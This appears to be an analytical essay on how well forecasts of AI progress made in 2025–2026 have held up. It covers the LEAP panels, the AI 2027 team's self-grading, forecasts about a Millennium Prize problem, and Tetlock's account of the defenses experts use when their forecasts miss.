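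The panel's worst forecasts were for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader replied that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them. A model that solves 20% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 right about one time in six. The 33% score was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, but the panel did underestimate progress, since Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

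The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. In a survey that opened on April 20, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, compared with 1.5 hours at the time. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median date for an eight-hour horizon as 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts. Over nine months, superforecasters' expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040 also rose about twice as much as experts'. People who have been underestimating something should revise their forecasts in this way, but the revision doesn't show that they have now moved far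 enough.

These misses don't show how accurate the panel was overall, because Todd was arguing that almost everyone had underestimated AI, and surprising results get more attention than unsurprising ones. Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

### How the writers of *AI 2027* graded it

*AI 2027* made many checkable predictions for 2025 and 2026, and its team has graded them more than once. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) expressed each numerical result as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50% means that something changed half as fast as in the scenario. It put the overall pace at about 65%. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at the start of 2027, 21 months after *AI 2027* was published. At 65% of the pace, that would take 32 months, until the end of 2027.

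The 65% depends on the averaging method. Averaging within each category of prediction first, and then across categories, gave between 58% and 66%. Treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. For example, if seven computing predictions were at 100% and eight others, spread evenly over four categories, were at 55%, the average by prediction would be 76% and the average by category 64%.

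The team preferred to average by category because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI would be able to do with it. That is a good reason, and averaging this way gave them a lower grade, so they can't have chosen it to flatter themselves. It would still have been better to set the weights when they published the scenario.

The team also had to decide what counted as the prediction. METR's time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the team's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the incorrect curve they had published on the website. The published curve is the fairer test of what they told the public, since readers saw it, but the model's trajectory better tests their forecasting method.

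By August 2026, the team's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the team had removed some older predictions. One of these was that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. Removing a miss that large would raise the average. The team also removed some predictions about computing power, which may have lowered it. Nobody can tell how much of the rise came from faster progress without a grade for the same list on both dates.

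Some grades also rest on the team's own estimates. Nobody directly measures how much AI speeds up AI research, so the team compared its old prediction with its new estimate. It found this area behind schedule partly because it had lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. The grading of other predictions is open to dispute. The scenario said that the most extreme chatbot incidents of 2023 and 2024 would not recur, except where users provoked them. In 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had written, and the team did not say clearly whether this counted. A commenter objected that the team had graded the size of the leading company's lead without naming the company.

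The team's largest error in the August review concerned public attention to AI, which they had measured with an opinion survey whose results hardly changed. They wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure, since AI does seem much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters seldom question a measure that has just confirmed their prediction. The fair solution is to record the miss, note the doubt, and use the better measure for the next forecast. The AI Digest respondents made a similar error. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

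The team deserves credit for publishing a spreadsheet that lets others recalculate the grade, and for pointing out that one accurate passage was already true when they wrote it. But even a perfect grade for 2025 and 2026 would leave untested the scenario's main claim, that AI will sharply accelerate AI research in 2027. The team itself expects the end of 2026 to be too early to know.

### Famous hits and misses

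As of September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's public scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), listed 11 of the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Of the five that had come due, it counted one as a hit and four as misses. Most forecasters in the surveys and tournaments had expected too little progress on benchmarks, but a reader of the scorecard could conclude that people who predict fast progress are usually wrong.

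The predictions that get the most attention tend to be extreme. If 100 people forecast a date and the group is right on average, the ten most dramatic forecasts will still mostly be too early.

The problem gets worse when a prediction becomes famous because of its result. Suppose that 60 of 100 predictions come true. If people remember five of those 60, but 20 of the 40 that failed because failures are funnier, a list of famous predictions will show a success rate of 20%. An admirer who remembers 30 of the successes and five of the failures will report 86%. Neither figure measures how accurate the forecasters were. The ledger's six open predictions should eventually make a fairer sample, because they were listed before anyone knew their results.

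Grading each claim as a hit or a miss also loses information. The ledger's one hit is an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, for a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano at about 8%, so Yudkowsky did better by about 2 to 1, but he had not predicted that it would probably happen. One of the misses is the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would soon write 90% of code. Todd found that when AI company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months. That is a much smaller error than being wrong about the direction of progress.

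Sometimes the test used to grade a prediction doesn't match its claim. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger's test is whether AI displaced radiologists, and its evidence is that their number in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That rise shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but not whether AI could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, which was the forecast behind the advice.

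### Forecasts that have no answer yet

Most AGI forecasts have not come due, and some will be impossible to grade even when they do. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found it hard to learn much from past long-range forecasts, partly because they were often too imprecise to judge. If forecasts are precise enough, a reviewer can at least check whether they are consistent with one another.

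The simplest checks compare a forecaster's probabilities with each other. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 can't consistently give it 35% by 2035. Conditional forecasts also have to average out to the overall one, weighted by how likely each condition is, so a person who would raise an estimate after one result must be willing to lower it after the opposite result.

In LEAP's AGI forecast, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, and the institute's summary gives 2050 as the forecast. But half of 80% is 40%, so the answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 and an overall median between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is rough because it combines the medians of many people's answers.

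A future panel vote makes the question possible to settle, but it means people are forecasting the vote rather than the progress itself. The two are easy to confuse, and *Introducing LEAP* includes a correction about another question that depends on what panelists will say. Someone who expects 20% of panelists to describe progress as rapid has not given rapid progress a 20% chance, and might think it almost impossible.

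A reviewer can also check whether a forecaster's updates keep going in the same direction. If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated and they use new evidence properly, they should not be able to predict which way their next update will go. Someone whose predicted AGI date has moved earlier many times in a row may have been updating too little each time, although a run of surprises would produce the same pattern.

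The total size of the updates matters too. If a forecaster starts at probability *p* and handles evidence correctly, the squared changes should add up on average to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question resolves. Starting from 20%, that is 0.16. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 50% and back, twice, has already reached 4 × 0.3² = 0.36. One person might do this for good reasons, but if most forecasters exceed the expected total, they are overreacting to the news. These checks only test consistency, so a forecaster can pass them and still be completely wrong.

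Another approach is to find earlier events that bear on the distant question. In a Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Recording in advance how far each answer should move each side makes it harder for either to explain the answer away.

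AI could make such checks much easier. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and a reviewer could ask one for thousands of related probabilities. It is less clear how well they answer conditional questions, which Alexander lists among the remaining challenges.

Reciprocal scoring, developed by Karger and colleagues, grades forecasters before the answer is known. Each person predicts the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, and scores well by coming close to it. If you think the other group is careful and well informed, your best guess about its median should be close to your best guess about the truth. The method gives people a reason to work hard on a question about 2100, and the 2022 tournament used it for questions nobody could check for decades.

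Reciprocal scoring is much less useful for deciding who was right about AI, because the other group may share a mistake. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 privately gave AI a 15% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025, and knew that the others would say about 2%. To get the best expected score, that person should have reported 15% under an ordinary scoring rule but about 2% under reciprocal scoring.

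## How verdicts on forecasters and skeptics changed in 2025 and 2026

AGI forecasts cannot yet be checked against what happened, but commentators have judged the forecasters anyway. Their judgments have reversed more than once since the spring of 2025, even though many of the forecasts had not changed. Each reversal followed two kinds of news, which people tended to mix together. News about the world, such as a faster trend, should change everyone's forecasts, but opinions of earlier work should change only with news about how well someone had reasoned, such as a mistake in a model.

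### Praise in April 2025, doubt by January 2026

Alexander announced *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025. He began the post with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo had described the next five years of AI. "He got it all right", Alexander wrote, and then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he expected had not happened.

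Nine months later, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "leading AI doomsayer" and said he and his co-authors were "backpedaling". It described broader skepticism about AGI dates and reported Marcus's view that Kokotajlo's darker scenarios were speculative fiction. Its caveat that 2027 had been "only a central estimate" was wrong, because Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028. Other outlets made similar mistakes that month.

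By then AI had progressed at roughly two thirds of the scenario's pace, which was new evidence and a good reason to forecast somewhat later dates. The group had also corrected errors in its forecasting model, and those errors do count against its April 2025 work.

Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted by eWeek, argued that the inertia of institutions, infrastructure and politics slows everything down. That may be true, but the argument was just as available in April 2025, when FutureSearch built a similar one into its forecast. A slow year made the argument more popular but added little evidence for it.

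### The April 2026 revisions

FutureSearch seemed to be winning the argument in January 2026. Over the previous year, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032, both closer to FutureSearch's date. In April, both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier.

According to FutureSearch, Lifland and Kokotajlo changed their timelines partly because the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5 as they had assumed. Lifland was also impressed by how coding agents performed in real work. Kokotajlo was so struck by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of how capable an AI must be to automate coding.

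By a rough calculation, the faster trend accounts for most of the change, and the other reasons only have to explain the rest. Suppose AI needed 12 more doublings in task length, from an hour and a half to about three working years. These would take 66 months at a steady 5.5 months each and 48 months at 4 months each, so the date would move 18 months earlier. If each doubling took 8% less time than the last, as on the curve the group now prefers, the date would move about 12 months earlier.

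Nearly all of this was new information about AI. It gave little reason to think that the January forecasts had been careless, since forecasters could not have used evidence from models that did not exist yet. Kokotajlo's lower requirement is a partial exception because he revised an old assumption, but he did so after seeing a new model.

FutureSearch's own change is harder to assess. The article's author had found *AI 2027* "farfetched" in April 2025. A year later, the author thought many of its predictions were "scarily close" to reality and moved their forecast from 2032 to 2031. But FutureSearch's published median was 2033, and 2032 was its figure before it adjusted for outside events. The change was therefore either one year or two, depending on which figure is the starting point, and it is measured from a group's old forecast to one person's new one.

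Several of the author's examples have little to do with when AI will automate coding. In the scenario, the Pentagon starts contracting with the leading AI company, which later sidelines "AI safety sympathizers" on its staff. In reality, the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, then declared the whole company a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 after Anthropic refused some of the government's terms, and a federal judge blocked the declaration. That dispute would be about equally likely whether superhuman coders were coming in 2029 or 2036.

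Anthropic's Mythos model is better evidence. It found thousands of serious security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic said this ability emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. *AI 2027* had described a model becoming a good hacker in the same way.

The author admits a story is hard to grade, because nobody can count how many of its details were right. The article focuses on the matches and names only one clear absence, China's small role so far. Even so, a year is a modest update. The author still thinks the obstacles FutureSearch predicted are real, but now expects a different amount of delay from them.

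### Todd and Patel in the autumn

When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, many readers complained that the article repeated the hype of AI company leaders. In October 2026, Todd reviewed the article and found its numbers too cautious. By Todd's account, superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and company leaders were almost the only people to have been too optimistic. Even *AI 2027* was too low on revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually around $65 billion.

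In November, Patel (2026) announced a larger change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps in 2027.

Some of his reasons were new facts. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of its own use of AI. Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

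The rest was an analogy. AI had become extremely good at mathematics, where it can check its answers, and Patel thinks AI research is similar because a researcher can measure whether a new method trains better models. One reader objected that most of the work in AI research is defining a good measure. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel could have drawn the analogy before 2026, but it would have been much weaker before AI had shown what it could do in mathematics.

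Patel still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities, and says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He now expects AI that is narrowly good at AI research to supply the missing abilities. His earlier forecast was not foolish, since Lifland, who had done much more modeling, had a median of 2035 for AGI in January 2026.

### Forecasts about unsolved mathematics

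Mathematics figured in the autumn's verdicts more than any other field, and people had made an unusual number of forecasts about it, though not all about the same question. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 predicted when AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the prize problems, which later reports identified as the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

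LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts that August and September on a broader question, whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Metaculus opened a stricter question in October 2024, which required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alexander reports what the best human and AI forecasters expected in the summer of 2026.

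| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Median about 2054 |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | Within a year or a year and a half |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Mayland | Same survey | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Todd | Probably the same survey | 7% by December 2027 |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | Mid-2026 | 26.5% before 2030, median December 2035 |
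| Top human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% in 2026 |

Todd also credits one person, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, with predicting in July 2025 that the progress would come. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its staff heard rumors on September 1 that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and then had an unreleased model work on all the open ones. By the company's account, the model's agents had a solution after about 88 hours, and checking it by computer took another 17.

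The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster complained that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, using AI heavily, and had made a breakthrough on August 15. He said OpenAI began only after information about their work reached it. OpenAI told him that its model did not look up user data. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but "not without controversy". According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

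### Which of these forecasts were unreasonable when made

A median forecast of 2054 for a problem solved in 2026 is a smaller miss in probability than the 28-year gap suggests. If AI had the same chance of solving such a problem every year until it succeeded, a median 30 years away would imply about a 4.5% chance of a solution in the first two years. Researchers who expected the yearly chance to grow over time would have put less than 4.5% on a solution in 2025 or 2026.

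The history of the prize also supported a late date. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, so an AI as good as the whole profession might have needed decades to solve another. This argument is weaker if thousands of copies of an AI can work day and night. The survey's median was probably too late even on the evidence of 2024, because it gave too little weight to the chance that AI would improve at mathematics as fast as it was improving elsewhere. A researcher could still reasonably have given the early years a 5% chance.

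Todd calls the 7% estimate "woefully off" and gives two reasons for the error. FrontierMath scores rose faster than expected, and Todd had thought there might be a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Many mathematicians and forecasters believed in that gap. A domain expert on the LEAP panel wrote that the AI of 2025 could apply known techniques but did not seem capable of creative mathematics "at all".

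If Todd was answering LEAP's question, though, the 7% may turn out to be a good forecast. Mayland pointed out that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, says so. According to MathWorld's summary, the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years, so a solution from September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028. If no other solution qualifies by the end of 2027, Todd's 7% will get a Brier score of 0.005, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. As a forecast of whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by then, the same 7% scores 0.86. Todd's expectation about AI's abilities was wrong in either case.

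The 5% forecast for 2026 needs a closer look because the forecasters had much more evidence. On June 11, 2026, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results that "challenge AI's promise" on fluid equations and suggested that people might do better. The Metaculus figure of 26.5% before 2030 implies only about a 4% chance for the second half of 2026, if the probability was spread evenly. Buckmaster and Alpöge's breakthrough had not happened yet, and OpenAI had not started.

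But earlier in 2026, AI had begun to solve open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although skeptics replied that nobody had tried hard to solve those problems. By August 11, Litt (2026) had written in *The End of Mathematics* that "we are at the start of a massive explosion of mathematical outputs". In June, a forecaster could have defended any estimate from about 3% to 20%. By late August, 5% was too low, even for someone who had heard none of the rumors.

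Schmidt was right, but Todd's review doesn't include Schmidt's reasons or a probability. If Schmidt relied on Hassabis's statement, he had a real basis for his forecast. Mayland gave that statement more weight than anything else, while asking whether it was hyperbole, and estimated a 40% chance by 2030, compared with the median expert's 20%. A forecaster who called the same result certain in July 2025 would have gone well beyond the evidence.

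Marcus went too far in the other direction when he called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". A quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an even chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030. Marcus could reasonably have called the forecast unlikely, but he had no good grounds for dismissing it altogether when he wrote, and that would still be true if OpenAI's agents had found nothing.

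### Whether the forecasters' methods were at fault

Alexander calls AI "a forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, because the best forecasters underestimate it every year. He adds that some experts don't agree that there is a problem.

Missed forecasts may not mean that anything is wrong with the forecasters' methods. Someone who gives 5% to each of twenty unrelated events should expect one of them to happen, and people will remember that one and forget the other nineteen. Even a run of misses in one direction is weak evidence over only a few years. If forecasters were equally likely to aim too high or too low each year, they would still have a 1 in 16 chance of aiming too low four years in a row.

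The pattern is also less consistent than Alexander suggests. Steinhardt's forecasts for mid-2023 were about right, and the AI Digest respondents overestimated 2025 progress on SWE-Bench Verified.

But forecasters can adjust for their past errors, and by the summer of 2026 they had reason to. They had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics three times, with the MATH scores in 2022, the Olympiad gold in 2025 and FrontierMath soon afterward. Someone whose usual methods gave 5% had good reason to say 8% or 10%. It is fair to criticize forecasters for not making that adjustment, and it would be just as fair if the Navier–Stokes problem were still open. But the fault is much smaller than the gap between 5% and what happened suggests.

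### Unearned credit and undeserved blame

Fast AI progress makes people who predicted it look wise about other subjects too. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checks each claim in Kokotajlo's 2021 post and finds that the technical forecasts mostly held up, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. Nardo credits these successes to taking trends seriously even when they pointed to outcomes that sounded like science fiction. A reviewer can check whether a forecaster did this. People who merely enjoyed bold predictions deserve much less credit, but they are also being praised this autumn.

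*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) gives forecasters more limited credit. Williams separates the direction people expect AI to take from the speed and scale they expect. Many skeptics agreed that AI would keep improving and might one day speed up its own development. The dispute was over whether this would take three years or thirty, and being right about the direction does little to settle it.

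People unfairly blame short-timeline forecasters when a single year passes. In January 2026 they were already faulting Kokotajlo over 2027, though he had never given that year most of his probability. It is also unfair to call skeptics fools because something they thought unlikely has happened. Mayland's 2% and Marcus's "pure fantasy" both sound dismissive today, but Mayland had read the prize rules and thought it more likely than not that AI would solve or help to solve such a problem by 2040.

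Skeptics can also get credit merely because a deadline passes. The year and a half Hassabis gave in January 2025 ended in July 2026 with no announced solution to a Millennium problem. Anyone who had doubted him could have claimed vindication then, but would have looked foolish about two months later, on September 8, after an OpenAI model solved the problem DeepMind was reportedly working on. The doubter's reasons were the same on both dates. Because the solution was OpenAI's, it is weak evidence of how close DeepMind had been.

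### "Almost right" and "only the timing was off"

Forecasters who miss usually have an explanation. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, as Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls, noticed in the 1980s that respected experts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He began collecting experts' predictions, and later asked those who had been wrong what they made of it. His 1998 paper *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* describes how they protected their theories. In terms of AI, the main defenses would sound like this:

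| Defense | An example about AI |
|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I assumed that no government would slow AI down" |
| Something unforeseeable intervened | "Nobody could have expected a war over Taiwan" |
| It almost happened | "They were one breakthrough away" |
| Only the timing was off | "It's still coming, just two years later" |
| The subject is too unpredictable | "You can't judge anyone by one AI forecast" |

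Any of these can be true, but Tetlock found that experts applied them unevenly. They readily agreed that a predicted event had nearly happened when their own forecast had failed, but they denied that history had nearly gone against their theory when somebody suggested it. Experts who preferred simple, settled explanations did both more often.

A defense deserves to be taken seriously if it passes four checks:

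- The forecaster said it before the result, or the recorded forecast implies it.
- Some evidence for it exists apart from the miss itself.
- The forecaster accepts the same defense from opponents, and would accept less credit after an equally lucky hit.
- The forecaster still pays for the miss, by changing a probability or giving up a reason.

The last check matters most for claims about timing, because forecasters can defend a forecast indefinitely by saying the event hasn't happened yet. They can avoid this only if their original probabilities show how much each year without the event should count against the forecast.

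de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reviews an old opinion in a way that would pass. In 2025 de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later de Neufville thought that this "was probably true at the time", and had stopped being true. But de Neufville had also suspected that language models were the wrong tool, because they seemed poor at producing new insights, and gave up that reason once they began solving open problems in mathematics. The old observation survived, while the old explanation did not.

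### The test applied to Kokotajlo

Suppose that 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion and Kokotajlo says that only the timing of *AI 2027* was off. This defense easily passes the first check, because his median at publication was 2028, which put more than half of his probability on dates after 2027. He also moved his median later during 2025 because progress was slow. Apart from the miss, the evidence would be whatever the scenario got right, such as the ability of coding models to find security flaws. To pass the third check, he would have to let a skeptic with a median of 2040 say that AGI in 2032 was within the skeptic's forecast range.

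The defense covers only the April 2025 forecast. By late November 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. According to Patel, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while Erdil said about 20%. If 2028 ends without an explosion, the result will favor Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1, and Kokotajlo can't reduce that by pointing to the later median he gave earlier. If an explosion happens by then, the result will favor Kokotajlo by more than 2.5 to 1. Both men agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different, so neither result should settle the argument.

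### The test applied to Marcus

Marcus could defend "pure fantasy" by arguing that AI has solved problems people had already posed, but has not shown that it can find deep new questions. The philosopher Toby Ord makes that point about current systems, and Patel largely accepts it, adding that these systems solved a Millennium problem without that ability. Marcus might also point out that the Clay Institute has not awarded the prize, or that OpenAI began its search after hearing rumors of other people's success.

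All three points have independent evidence, so they pass the second check, but they fail the first because the dismissal, as Todd quotes it, included no such limits. Mayland can appeal to the prize rules because he based his 2% on them from the start, whereas Marcus would be making an excuse if he adopted them now. Marcus could still pass the last check by conceding that the phrase was too strong and raising his estimate of what AI will do in other fields where a computer can check the answer.

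His bet with Brundage is different because its terms were set in writing in December 2024. They require AI to manage eight of the ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If it manages only seven, he can say that success in mathematics was never enough to decide the bet, and Brundage cannot fairly object.
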